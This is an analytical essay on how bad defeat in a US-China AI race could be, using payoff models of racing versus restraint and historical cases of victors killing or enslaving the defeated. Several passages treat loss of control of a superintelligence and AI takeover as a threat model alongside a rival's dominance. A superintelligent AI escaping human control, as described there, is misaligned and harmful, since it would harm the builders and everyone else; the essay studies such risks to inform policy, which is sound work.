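# How bad life would be for the losers if a rival gained AI-enabled dominance

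## Who loses an AI race and what could happen to them

In an AI race, rival states or companies hurry to build very capable artificial intelligence before the others do. Today the phrase mostly refers to the United States and China. The goal is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the most competent humans at every kind of mental work, or superintelligence, which would far exceed them. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a stricter definition, under which a party is racing only if its decisions about advanced AI are driven mainly by the wish to get there first.

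By that test, it is unclear whether the United States and China are both racing. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find little in China's public statements or conduct to suggest that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. Neither government has settled what winning would mean. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* describes three competing views of victory and continuing disagreement within each superpower.

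It's unclear what losing an AI race means, which is unsurprising if nobody has said what winning means. People who want their country to race say that defeat would be intolerable, but mostly don't elaborate.

### Why the winner might dominate everyone else

The potential losers of an AI race fear that a rival will gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, named a decisive strategic advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, following Bostrom, define this as a level of "technological and other advantages" that lets its holder "achieve complete world domination". This is a very high bar. Several states can already destroy a rival with nuclear weapons, but none of them can rule the world, because the others can strike back. The advantage needed also changes over time. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have conquered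 the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes how people who expect AI-enabled dominance think it would come about. Once AI systems take over the research that improves AI, whoever has the best systems would also improve them fastest, so even a small lead would grow. The leader would then apply those systems to weapons and industry, including missile defences good enough to blunt nuclear retaliation, cyberattacks that disable it, drone swarms and automated factories. Eventually it could disarm its rivals with little loss to itself, shut down their AI programmes by threat or force, and stop them from recovering. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) adds that the leap would have to be sudden, because rivals who saw a slow one coming could catch up or interfere.

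Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that leading an AI race would bring dominance so smoothly. A lead of one step may be too short for the leader to dominate anyone, and a long lead is hard to keep, since a rival can steal the trained model or sabotage or bomb the data centres before the leader pulls away. They don't consider these arguments conclusive.

It is also unclear how far superior power can force obedience. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, notes that the United States failed in Vietnam and Afghanistan against much weaker opponents, and that the few inhabitants of North Sentinel Island still drive off outsiders with stone-age tools. These examples prove less than they seem to, because Mateusz is asking whether a winner could impose its will without causing morally unacceptable harm, and a winner that didn't mind killing would find it easier. The Sentinelese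 also have little that anyone wants, so outsiders have little reason to subdue them.

If the doubters are right and the winner gains no decisive advantage, losing would be much less bad. The other countries could resist the winner together and perhaps catch up. The argument for racing depends on the winner gaining that advantage, in which case its decisions would determine what happens to everyone else, including whether they survive.

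### The people who could lose

At least five groups could come under the winner's power, and they would not all lose the same things. The phrases "losing to China" and "losing to America" obscure this by making a country sound like a single person.

The rival state's rulers have the most obvious stake. Rendall and colleagues, criticising one American plan for victory, note that it seems to end with Washington either intimidating Beijing into accepting its safety rules or disarming and overthrowing the Chinese government. The difference would matter enormously to a member of the Politburo, but ordinary Chinese citizens might notice little of it, depending on how the overthrow went. American leaders facing a dominant China would have just as much to lose personally, and in both countries the leaders decide whether to race. Katzke and Futerman treat states as actors that put their own survival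 above everything and count being at a rival's mercy as a worst case. That may describe governments fairly, but being at a rival's mercy is not necessarily the worst case for the people they rule.

If China or the United States lost an AI race, nearly all of the losers would be ordinary citizens, of whom China has some 1.4 billion and the United States about 340 million. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that the usual American fear is of human-rights abuses, the end of free elections and permanent totalitarian control. Chinese citizens have no free national elections to lose, but they could lose their country's independence, and the collapse of their political order could harm them far more than that loss would.

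The winner's allies could lose too. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, argues for "sovereign AI", in which a country shapes and deploys the technology in its own interests. It says one alternative is to commit fully to one superpower in return for access, security and lower costs. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls this kind of bet the "Vassal's Wager" and argues that an ally could back the winner and still have no recourse if the winner later violated its sovereignty. In *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?*, Davidson imagines the US producing 99% of world output, with Britain, Japan and South Korea far behind even though they had helped it win.

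Many of these allies are middle powers, states with developed economies but no frontier AI developer of their own. Middle powers outside any alliance, and poor countries, would lose a race they never entered. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the interviewer Tom Reed in June 2026 that most countries outside the United States and China are on course to carry AI's risks and get almost none of its benefits. However, Leicht and Ball's *The Race Worth Winning* (2026) argues that middle powers can compete and even lead in putting frontier AI to work in their governments and economies. Poor countries have fewer resources for this. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* raises the possibility that AI independence is unrealistic for middle powers, and is more doubtful still about developing economies. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire*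 (2026) describes fears in Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia of becoming places where others extract data or sell surveillance technology. Davidson advises middle powers to bargain with what the superpowers need from them, such as chips and chipmaking machines. Most poor countries have neither, and even for countries that do, bargaining works only before someone has won the race.

The losers who are easiest to overlook are most of the people in the winning country. AI that lets a state overpower every foreign army also lets the few people who control that AI overpower everyone at home, and Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup far more likely. If no institution could check their power, the best possible outcome might be an "enlightened despotism". An American victory could then leave most Americans, much like their allies, dependent on the goodwill of the people in charge.

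### Five outcomes

A decisive advantage is an ability, and its definition doesn't specify how the holder would use it. Five outcomes cover most of what people fear from a rival's victory.

| Outcome | What it might look like | Survival | Material living standard | Standing relative to the winner | Political freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | The winner's weapons, or a famine after its attack, kill the losing population | None | None | None | None |
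| Poverty | Families go short of food and medicine while the winner takes or withholds what they need to recover | Yes, though many die early | Low | Far below | Anything from self-rule to none |
| Subjugation | Cameras follow a people whom the winner forces to work, or to give up their language | Yes | Low or tolerable | Below | None, and the winner punishes those who seek it |
| Wealth with political subordination | A family has a fine house, excellent doctors and no say over the foreign power that sets the rules | Yes | High | Possibly far below | No effective say, perhaps wide personal liberty |
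| A state worse than death | A captor keeps alive a prisoner who would rather die | Yes, against the person's will | Usually very low | At the captor's mercy | None |

Political and economic losses can occur separately. A beaten country might keep its own parliament but lose its trade, leaving its people free but poor. Another might grow richer every year under a foreign governor. People there would escape absolute deprivation, the lack of what a decent life needs, but might still suffer relative deprivation, which is having less than the people they compare themselves with.

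Davidson's hopes for the middle powers are another case where the table's columns differ. Under the proposal, the United States would build a superintelligence that refuses to attack other nations or interfere with their sovereignty. In the version of the plan on the website of the research organisation Forethought, citizens of those nations "could be very rich absolutely" and live free of American interference while their countries fall far behind in economic power. They would lose standing but keep their liberty, at least for as long as the restraint held. Without the restraint, they would be in the fourth row of the table, even if their daily lives stayed the same.

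"Defeat" in an AI race could mean anything from a massacre to a comfortable life in a country that no longer runs its own affairs. Two people who agree that defeat would be terrible may be picturing different outcomes, and if so, they would probably disagree about how much danger is worth accepting to prevent it.

One victory could also affect groups among the losers differently. The winner might imprison the old leadership, enrich the cities and drive a restive minority into forced labour. Conditions could change over time too, with a decade of hunger followed by wealth.

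### A rival's victory and loss of control

"Losing the race" usually covers two events, a rival's victory and a loss of control, and neither implies the other. If a rival wins, people on its side direct the AI, whereas after a loss of control nobody does. Katzke and Futerman use "loss of control" for the possibility that people can no longer meaningfully constrain what a superintelligence does, even when it acts in ways they never intended. Such a catastrophe would harm the country that built the system along with everyone else. Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion partly by this distinction. Experts who expect the first developer to dominate the world assume that its operators will keep control of the AI, and those who expect extinction or permanent disempowerment assume that they won't.

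War is a third possibility, since a state that sees itself falling behind may attack before anyone has won. Rendall and colleagues treat being overtaken, triggering a war and losing control as separate dangers of a race.

Some dangers may also be much more likely than others. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* puts the chance of one nation dominating at about 17%, of several nations sharing power at 25%, and of an existential catastrophe at 58%. The 17% comes from multiplying a two-thirds chance that the leading project tries for dominance by a one-quarter chance that the attempt doesn't end in catastrophe. These are only one author's guesses. But someone with similar estimates could think a rival's victory would be dreadful and still worry mostly about other outcomes, especially since the 17% includes victories by their own side.

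### A scale for losing

A simple scale for comparing these outcomes sets winning at 1 and death or extinction at 0. The loser's payoff, L, is what a rival's victory is worth to a losing party if AI stays under human control.

Values of L between 0 and 1 describe how a person would choose between losing and a gamble. Suppose a person can either lose for certain or take a gamble that brings victory with probability *p* and death otherwise. L is the value of *p* at which the person is indifferent between the two. Someone with an L of 0.9 would accept up to a 10% chance of death for a chance of victory, while someone with an L of 0.2 would accept up to an 80% chance. If losing is worse than death, L is below 0, because the person would choose certain death over losing.

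Taken literally, the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which Rendall and colleagues quote from a recent strategy paper, puts L below 0. Many who repeated it probably meant only that they would run some risk of nuclear war to avoid communist rule, which is compatible with an L of 0.9. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton as saying it was "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run the chance that the first atomic test would burn off the atmosphere and end mankind. If that chance was small, his view implies an L close to 1. Compton need not have thought slavery tolerable, because the 0 on his scale was the end of everybody, which is so much worse that even slavery ranks close to 1. A person who thinks only of their own death has a different 0 and may well arrive at a different L.

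L is the average value of the possible outcomes of losing, weighted by their probabilities. As an invented example, if losers have a 90% chance of a life worth 0.8 and a 10% chance of death, worth 0, then L is 0.72. If the 10% outcome were instead a state worth −5, L would drop to 0.22, even though the more likely outcome is the same.

L differs between groups of losers. A deposed minister awaiting trial might put it near 0, while the minister's former subjects, if they are fed, housed and mostly left alone, might put it at 0.8. Winning is worth 1 to those who share in the victory, but it may be worth less to a citizen on the winning side who has no say over what the winners do next.

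## How the value of losing changes the case for racing

A government deciding whether to race has to guess L, at least implicitly. In the simplest case, it can accept certain defeat or race, winning with probability 1 − *c* and causing human extinction with probability *c*. As in the gamble that defines L, racing is the better choice only if *c* is below 1 − L. If L is below 0, racing is better however high *c* is.

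The same calculation can be reversed to infer L from the risk someone would accept. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who warn that officials might accept a "double-digit risk" of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. An official who would run a 10% risk but no more has an L of 0.9. One who would run a 60% risk has an L of 0.4 or less. Both might call defeat unacceptable, even though the first would place it close to winning on a scale from extinction to winning.

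### When both choices are risky

Real governments don't get to choose between certain defeat and a gamble. A country that holds back might still win, one that races might still lose, and either choice could end in catastrophe. Suppose that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and, if the country avoids that, a 60% chance of winning. Restraint carries a 5% risk and a 20% chance of winning. The values are then:

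- Racing: 0.85 × (0.6 + 0.4L) = 0.51 + 0.34L
- Restraint: 0.95 × (0.2 + 0.8L) = 0.19 + 0.76L

The two are equal when L is about 0.76. Below that, racing is better, and above it restraint is.

| L | Value of racing | Value of restraint | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.17 | −0.57 | Racing |
| 0 | 0.51 | 0.19 | Racing |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.57 | Racing |
| 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.77 | About equal |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.87 | Restraint |

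The value of losing (L) affects the case for restraint more than the case for racing, because a country that holds back has a 76% chance of surviving but losing, against 34% for a country that races. Its future therefore depends more on how the winner behaves.

These inputs are only illustrative, and changing them changes the answer a lot. If racing carried a 30% risk of catastrophe, the break-even value of L would fall to about 0.48. At a 10% risk, it would rise to about 0.88. If the risk stayed at 15% but racing gave only a 40% chance of winning, the break-even value would be 0.6. Settling the question therefore requires knowing both L and these probabilities.

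Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the decision to race depends on how bad losing would be. The United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. It also believes there is a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If the United States thinks Chinese dominance is exactly as bad as loss of control, it will build because the threat from China seems more likely, even though extinction would destroy the state along with everyone else.

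A different L could reverse this. Suppose the United States only wants to survive, and so values the status quo as highly as winning. Suppose also that a Chinese project would carry the same 10% risk of losing control. Building is then worth 0.9 and holding back is worth 0.8 + 0.18L, so the United States should hold back if L is above about 0.56. Americans could dislike Chinese dominance and still put L that high, as long as they thought it somewhat closer to winning than to extinction.

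### How race models score a defeat

Much of the later work on AI races builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. If the winner's safety level is *s*, the AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

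A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is its enmity towards the others. L is therefore 1 − *e*. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at an enmity of 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simple gamble, the risk is fixed and L determines whether the government should accept it. Here L also affects how much risk the teams create. A team that cuts its safety a little wins more often, and each extra win is worth more when its L is lower, but the team also risks a disaster in the races it would have won anyway. If no team knows anyone's capability, these effects balance when each team sets its safety at µ/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams, or at 1 if that figure is higher. With two teams and a µ of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 75% when L is 0, 50% when L is 0.5, and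 zero once L reaches 0.75, because the teams then take every precaution.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects. A believable promise from each side to treat the other well after winning should help too, since it would raise L. But the promise would only reduce enmity that comes from fear of what the winner will do. A team might also have high enmity because it can't stand coming second, and the model uses a single number for both kinds. The model also gives every team the same enmity and caps it at 1, which leaves out teams that hate each other so much that they would prefer a disaster to a rival's triumph, though Armstrong and colleagues mention them.

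Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, separate the badness of defeat from the badness of catastrophe. Two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause for safety. A pause only delays development, so one of them still wins. A state gets 1 for winning safely, 1 − W for losing safely and −C if anyone loses control. W is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1. It covers the rivals' hostility, any benefits that spill over to the loser and how quickly a win becomes a military advantage. C can be above 1, so extinction can be much worse than victory is good.

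At W = 1 the winner takes everything and the loser gets 0. This is milder than the worst case in the older model, because catastrophe now has a payoff below 0. Putting these payoffs on a scale where winning is 1 and catastrophe is 0 gives L = 1 − W/(1 + C). If the winner takes everything, L is 0.5 when C is 1 and 0.9 when C is 9. A country could therefore lose everything at stake in the race and still have a high L, because extinction would be much worse.

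Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and that pausing carries none. They base the 15% on surveys in which AI researchers' median forecast of extinction is about 5%, but many of them see at least a 10% chance of some comparable disaster. Their charts show when each state would pause, first with W at 1 and then with W at 0.7. Pausing makes sense at a lower C when the winner's advantage is smaller. For two equally capable states with little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give these thresholds:

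| Winner's advantage | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| W = 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Both rows give the same thresholds for L. Below 0.61, both states race. From 0.61 up to 0.90, each will pause if it trusts the other to do so. At 0.90 or above, each will pause even if the other races. Roussel and colleagues also chart a higher level of uncertainty about the technology, at which the thresholds drop to about 0.43 and 0.68 because cutting corners gives a less reliable lead.

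The value of losing, L, matters most to the country that is behind. Suppose one state has an 80% chance of winning if both pause. The leader would keep to a mutual pause at almost any L, while the laggard would need an L of about 0.76. So if the United States is ahead, an agreement to pause depends more on what the Chinese government expects life to be like under American dominance than on what Americans expect under Chinese dominance. Roussel and colleagues' model can't represent that difference directly because it gives both states the same W. It also can't represent an L below 0, because W never exceeds 1.

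An L of 0 means that people might as well be dead, but a payoff of 0 can also mean only that a country failed to win a prize. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) measures defeat in money. The loser keeps a share of the market for AGI, which is about 0 if the winner takes everything, and a catastrophe has a separate cost. A country could get none of that market and still have its farms, hospitals and factories.

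Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also use a 0, but only to rank the outcomes. They begin with the case for racing as its supporters see it. If neither side races, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. They then lower the payoff for a mutual race to 1 because of its dangers, lower the payoff for racing alone to 3 because it may not bring dominance, and raise the payoff for mutual restraint to 5 because cooperation has benefits of its own. The result is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint from the other.

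Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign 0 throughout to the side that holds back while its rival races. Since only the order of the payoffs counts, that 0 means "worst of the four outcomes", whether the losers would live well or in misery. They say in a footnote that extinction may be substantially worse than a rival's dominance, which could change the order, but they set the point aside. Suppose, as an invented example, that a mutual race has a 40% chance of catastrophe and otherwise gives each side an even chance of winning, while a rival racing alone has a 15% chance of catastrophe and otherwise wins. If catastrophe is worth 0, winning 1 and losing L, then joining the race is worth 0.3 + 0.3L and staying out is worth 0.85L. A country with an L above about 0.55 should stay out even if it is sure that its rival will race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should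 do when it is sure of that, but L is one of the things it would need to know to decide.

These researchers all assume a value for L, or a range of values, and calculate what follows, rather than estimating L from what a winner would do to the losers. Their results can show how high L must be for restraint to make sense, but whether it is that high depends on how likely the winner would be to kill, rob, govern or ignore the losers.

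### When a milder defeat makes racing more tempting

A higher L has favoured restraint in every case so far, but it can also favour racing. Aarne and Petrie (2025) ask in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* whether two powers would keep an agreement to limit AI if devices on their chips helped to verify or enforce it. Either power could cheat in secret, but once the other found out, it would drop the limits too and both would race.

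Aarne and Petrie value keeping the agreement at 1, winning the race at no more than 1.5, and both catastrophe and losing to the rival at 0. They assume the race has at least a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. On these assumptions, cheating is worthwhile only if the cheater has at least a 74% chance of winning the race it sets off. They think quick detection would make such good odds unlikely.

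Aarne and Petrie admit that it is probably unrealistic to treat defeat as being as bad as nuclear war or an AI takeover, because states would likely "prefer to be conquered by humans than destroyed by AIs". They also recognize that correcting this would make cheating more tempting, because a cheater has less to fear from losing the race if defeat is bearable. If L, the value of losing, is 0.3, a cheater would need only a 63% chance of winning for cheating to be worthwhile, and if L is 0.5 it would need 48%. Aarne and Petrie expect the first side to cheat to have about an even chance of winning even if the other side finds out quickly, so the agreement would probably fail at an L of 0.5.

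The effect of a higher L changes direction because it favors whichever choice is more likely to end in a safe defeat. If the rival races, a country that holds back is likely to lose, so a higher L makes holding back more attractive. If the rival keeps an agreement, a country can lose only by cheating, so a higher L makes cheating more attractive.

L can even drop out of the calculation. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, considers two sides that can each build a superintelligence or hold back. If only one builds, it either wins or loses control. It can't lose to the other side, so how bad losing would be has no effect on whether it should break a pause. That choice depends only on the chance of doom and how bad doom is compared with how good winning is. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance of it is enough for both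 sides to prefer a mutual pause. If it is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough.

That is true only while each side is sure that the other is holding back. A country that suspects cheating has to consider defeat again. In the post's model, with doom nine times as bad as winning is good and a 20% chance of doom, L is 0.8 if losing is as bad as winning is good. A country should then keep to the pause unless it thinks its rival is more than about 56% likely to be building secretly. If losing is five times as bad, L is 0.4 and the threshold drops to about 29%. Two countries that dread each other's victory can still have good reason to agree on a pause, but they need much better inspections. Confidence that the winner would be kind would reassure a country that fears being cheated, though it might also embolden one that is thinking of cheating.

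L also depends on how good winning is. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise value for winning, on a scale where the agreement is worth 1. A state that only wanted to keep what it has would value winning at about 1, while one that valued every extra bit of territory and resources equally might value it at 2 to 10. If winning were worth 10, life under the agreement would be worth only 0.1 on a scale where winning is 1, even though neither side had been conquered. One commenter on the forum post makes a similar point, that winning could mean using all the resources within humanity's reach for one's own values. A low L can therefore mean that defeat would be terrible, or only that victory would be extremely good, so people who say they would risk a great deal to avoid losing may be expressing how much they want to win.

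### Leaders and citizens

All of these models give each side a single payoff. Roussel and colleagues list this among their limitations, noting that national policy comes from many people and groups with their own aims, such as a governing party that wants to win the next election.

Leaders and citizens could agree about every probability and still disagree about whether to race. In the earlier example with risks of 15% and 5%, racing was better if L was below 0.76. Leaders who expect a victorious rival to imprison them might have an L of 0.2, which would make racing worth 0.58 to them and restraint 0.34. Citizens who expect to keep their homes, jobs and families might have an L of 0.85, which would make racing worth 0.80 to them and restraint 0.84. In the simplest gamble, where the alternative is certain defeat, these leaders would accept up to an 80% chance of extinction and these citizens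 up to 15%.

Citizens may also gain less from winning, because most of the benefits could go to whoever controls the AI. If victory is worth only 0.9 to them, the break-even value in the same example falls from 0.76 to 0.69, so they could prefer not to race even if losing were somewhat worse.

A commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* thinks that most people who might end up in charge of a superintelligence would produce very good futures in the long run, but that their political enemies would probably be the worst off at first. This is only an optimistic opinion, but if it is right, the people who decide whether to race have the most to fear from losing. The commenter also notes that leaders have a personal reason to hurry, because a superintelligence built soon might save them from dying of old age. That makes delay worse for them, but it doesn't necessarily make losing worse,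 since a rival's superintelligence might cure ageing too.

The public mostly hears how bad losing would be from people with a stake in the race. Rendall and colleagues observe that the technology industry does much of the American lobbying about a race with China. They compare this with past cases in which groups that had inside information and stood to gain from competitive policies exaggerated foreign threats. They also expect leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests before humanity's. The warnings may still be right, but a minister or an executive who says that defeat would be intolerable may be honestly describing L for themselves while estimating it poorly for everyone else.

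Losing isn't always worse for leaders than for citizens. A president might escape abroad with a fortune, or stay in office as the winner's client, while the winner persecutes a minority that has nowhere to go. Some citizens also care more about their country's independence than about their own comfort, and their L could be as low as any politician's. But if every citizen counts equally, the fate of a few thousand officials hardly changes the average. If most citizens have an L of 0.85, a government that races because its own L is 0.2 could expose them to a risk of extinction that they would accept defeat to avoid.

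## When victors killed, expelled or enslaved the defeated

Past victors often killed the people they defeated, whereas citizens who put L at 0.85 are assuming that the winner would let them live. The idea that war should involve only soldiers is fairly new. For most of history, as the military-history blog ACOUP notes in *Fireside Friday, December 8, 2023* (2023), people broadly assumed that enemy civilians were fair targets for mass violence or enslavement. In the oldest kind of warfare, civilians were often the main target, because the attackers wanted to force a neighbouring group to move away.

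Even a small chance of extermination lowers L noticeably. If survivors' lives would be worth 0.8, a 5% chance that the winner kills everyone reduces L to 0.76, which is the break-even point in the earlier example with risks of 15% and 5%. Estimating that chance requires some idea of why past victors killed.

### Terror and the removal of a rival

In 416 BC Athens ruled a naval empire and was in a long struggle with Sparta. It sent an army to the island of Melos, which had tried to stay neutral, and demanded that the islanders join its league and pay tribute or face destruction. The Melians refused, held out under siege until winter and then surrendered. The Athenians executed the men of fighting age, sold the women and children into slavery and settled 500 colonists on the island. No count of the dead survives. Some Melians probably starved before the surrender, since "Melian famine" became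 a Greek expression for extreme hunger.

The historian Thucydides, who wasn't there, wrote a dialogue in which Athenian envoys say they fear that if they leave Melos alone, the islands they already rule will think them weak and revolt. They don't fear Melos itself. Earlier in the same war, when the rebel city of Potidaea surrendered in 429 BC, the Athenians let the survivors leave. Two years later their assembly voted to kill every man in Mytilene, another rebel city, then reversed the decision the next day, although it still executed about a thousand. Athens could have destroyed all three cities, so its power alone doesn't explain why it destroyed only Melos. By 416 BC many Athenians had come to believe that mercy encouraged revolt.

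By 201 BC Carthage had lost two wars to Rome. The peace treaty that year took its overseas territories, limited its fleet to ten warships, imposed fifty years of payments and forbade it to wage war without Roman permission. By about 150 BC Carthage had paid in full, was prospering and posed no military threat, but a faction in the Roman Senate had long wanted to destroy it. The faction got a pretext when Carthage, without Rome's permission, fought back against a Roman ally that kept raiding its land.

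The Carthaginians tried to appease Rome by handing over their weapons, including 200,000 sets of armour and 2,000 catapults. The Roman commanders then demanded that they abandon their city and move 16 kilometres from the sea. The Carthaginians refused and held out for nearly three years. In the final assault, Roman soldiers spent a week killing the people they found as they moved through the city, and took prisoners only on the last day. Rome sold 50,000 survivors into slavery. Several historians put the city's earlier population at 150,000 to 250,000, which would mean 100,000 to 200,000 died or escaped. One much larger population estimate would make the toll several times higher. Nobody can separate those killed in the streets from those who died fighting or starved during the siege.

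Carthage's fate shows that becoming harmless doesn't make a defeated country safe. It had kept to most of a humiliating treaty for fifty years, and disarming only made it easier for Rome to destroy. *A Tale of Three Cities* (Kiernan 2023) describes how Rome also destroyed Corinth in 146 BC and the Spanish stronghold of Numantia in 133 BC. But Rome didn't set out to kill every Carthaginian speaker in Africa. It let many other cities of the same culture keep their own form of government, and people there went on speaking the language for centuries.

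### Land without its people

Under Generalplan Ost, or "Master Plan for the East", Nazi Germany intended to settle Germans across Poland, the Baltic states, Belarus, Ukraine and part of Russia. The planners intended to kill, starve, deport or enslave most of the people already living there and to turn a minority into Germans. In March 1941 Hitler said that one large region of occupied Poland should become purely German within 15 to 20 years, which meant removing 15 million Poles.

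The Germans had time to carry out only part of this. They expelled about 1.7 million Poles from their homes. In the region around Gdańsk, they displaced between 120,000 and 170,000 Polish citizens and brought in almost 120,000 German settlers to replace them. By one estimate, 11 million Slavs and 3 to 3.4 million Polish Jews died. Such totals include deaths from hunger, disease and forced labour as well as shootings and gassings, but the hunger was often deliberate. German officials planned to take food from Soviet cities knowing that millions would starve, and roughly three million Soviet soldiers died in German captivity, most from starvation, cold and disease.

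The wish for land doesn't explain all of this killing. The Germans also murdered Jews from France and Greece, where they had no plans for mass settlement, because Nazi ideology treated Jews as an enemy wherever they lived. The death toll also understates what a German victory would have meant. The Germans did this killing in a few years while fighting a war, and the planners abandoned the scheme because Germany was losing. A secure victor would have had decades to carry it out.

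In Tasmania the gap in technology was much larger. When the British began to colonise the island in 1803, its Aboriginal population was between 3,000 and 10,000. The historian Lyndall Ryan estimates about 7,000, while Nicholas Clements prefers 3,000 to 4,000. As settlers took hunting grounds for their sheep, scattered violence grew into the Black War, which lasted from the mid-1820s to 1832. The settlers had guns and the support of an empire, while the Aboriginal Tasmanians fought mainly with spears. Even so, they killed more than 200 colonists, and lost between 600 and 900 of their own people.

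If the original population was between 3,000 and 7,000, those deaths in the war were between 9% and 30% of it. Many killings went unrecorded, so the true share could be higher. Introduced diseases, the abduction of women and a collapse in births probably account for much of the rest of the decline. The colonial authorities moved the survivors to a mission on a smaller island, where disease killed many of them. By then the Aboriginal population was close to extinction, although thousands of Tasmanians today trace their descent from it.

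Some of this killing happened without a government decision. In February 1828 four employees of a sheep-farming company reportedly ambushed a group gathering food on a beach at Cape Grim and shot about 30 people, in reprisal for a raid on the company's flock. The governor didn't learn of it for almost two years. An extermination could happen under a winner's leaders even if they didn't want one, if they let people who want the land deal with those who live on it.

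### When governments kill civilians

A few cases can suggest motives, but they can't show which motives usually lead to killing, because they leave out the wars in which victors had the same motives and killed nobody. *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* (Downes, 2006) tests several possible causes against each other across wars between states from 1816 to 2003, and two stand out.

One cause of attacks on civilians is a long war of attrition. A government that is losing many soldiers and can't see how to win may target enemy civilians to limit its own losses and force the other side to give up. Downes uses the British blockade that starved Germany during the First World War as a case study. The other cause is an intention to annex territory. Civilians on the land can threaten the invading army and may rebel later, so the invader kills them or drives them out. Generalplan Ost fits this pattern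 closely. Melos fits less well, because Athens mainly wanted to frighten other islands.

Democracy protects enemy civilians less than many people would expect. *Restraint or Propellant?* (Downes 2007) finds that in wars of attrition, democracies kill about as many civilians as autocracies do, and perhaps more. They also don't seem to kill fewer in recent wars than in older ones. Civilians died in the American-led campaigns against Iraq in 1991 and 2003, but killing them was not the aim. *Targeting Civilians in War*, also by Downes, attributes this restraint partly to how quickly the attackers beat a much weaker opponent, which let them win without giving up their principles.

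On this evidence, American democracy may not do much to protect Chinese citizens if the US becomes dominant, and autocracy doesn't necessarily make a massacre of Americans likely if China does. Both populations could take some comfort from the fact that a country with a decisive strategic advantage can win quickly, so it has no reason to kill out of desperation. But a long war could come before anyone gains that advantage, and a quick victory wouldn't remove the annexation motive.

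Victors may also kill because they expect resistance to continue. Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay's *Draining the Sea* (2004) covers 147 wars between 1945 and 2000 and finds strong evidence that mass killing is often a calculated strategy against large guerrilla movements. Guerrillas are hard to find, but they depend on local people for supplies. Valentino describes those people as "virtually defenseless and impossible to conceal" (quoted in Political Violence at Glance, *Political Violence Thought of the Week*, 2012). Some governments therefore attack the villages instead of the fighters.

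Indiscriminate violence against civilians can defeat a guerrilla movement, which makes it more dangerous. Many writers on guerrilla war believe that such violence drives people to the rebels, but Downes's *Draining the Sea by Filling the Graves* offers the Second Boer War of 1899 to 1902 as a counterexample. The British burned farms and moved families into camps, where disease killed tens of thousands of people, most of them children, and the Boers eventually surrendered.

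It's unclear whether a stronger army makes civilians safer. A strong army has less reason to panic, controls its soldiers better and can pick out fighters from civilians. It is also better at killing civilians if its government wants them dead. *Military capacity and state perpetrated killings during internal conflicts* examines 60 governments and 195 rebel groups from 1990 to 2011 and finds that greater military capacity is associated with more killing of civilians when the political costs are low. A dominant winner would have more military capacity than any government in that data, and no foreign power could punish it. The political cost could then depend largely on whether its own citizens objected and had any influence, which they might. The study covers governments fighting rebels in their own countries, so its finding may not apply to foreign rule.

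### How often states disappeared, and what became of their people

In *The Return of Conquest?* (2022), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal defines "state death" as a state formally losing control of its foreign policy to another state. By Fazal's count, a state died every three years on average between 1816 and 1945, which comes to about 43 deaths. The world then had only a third as many states as it has now. About a quarter of all states in that period died violently at some point.

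A state can die while most of its people survive. Austria, Prussia and Russia divided Poland among themselves in the late 18th century, and it didn't reappear as a state for more than a hundred years. Japan annexed Korea in the early 20th century. Most Poles and Koreans went on living under foreign rulers, some of whom were brutal. By Fazal's definition, even the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq count as violent state deaths, although the United States didn't want either country's territory. Her figures therefore show that defeat commonly led to political subordination, but not how likely a victor was to slaughter the losers. Fazal adds, though, that states bent on annexation often attack civilians indiscriminately to subdue an area or even empty it.

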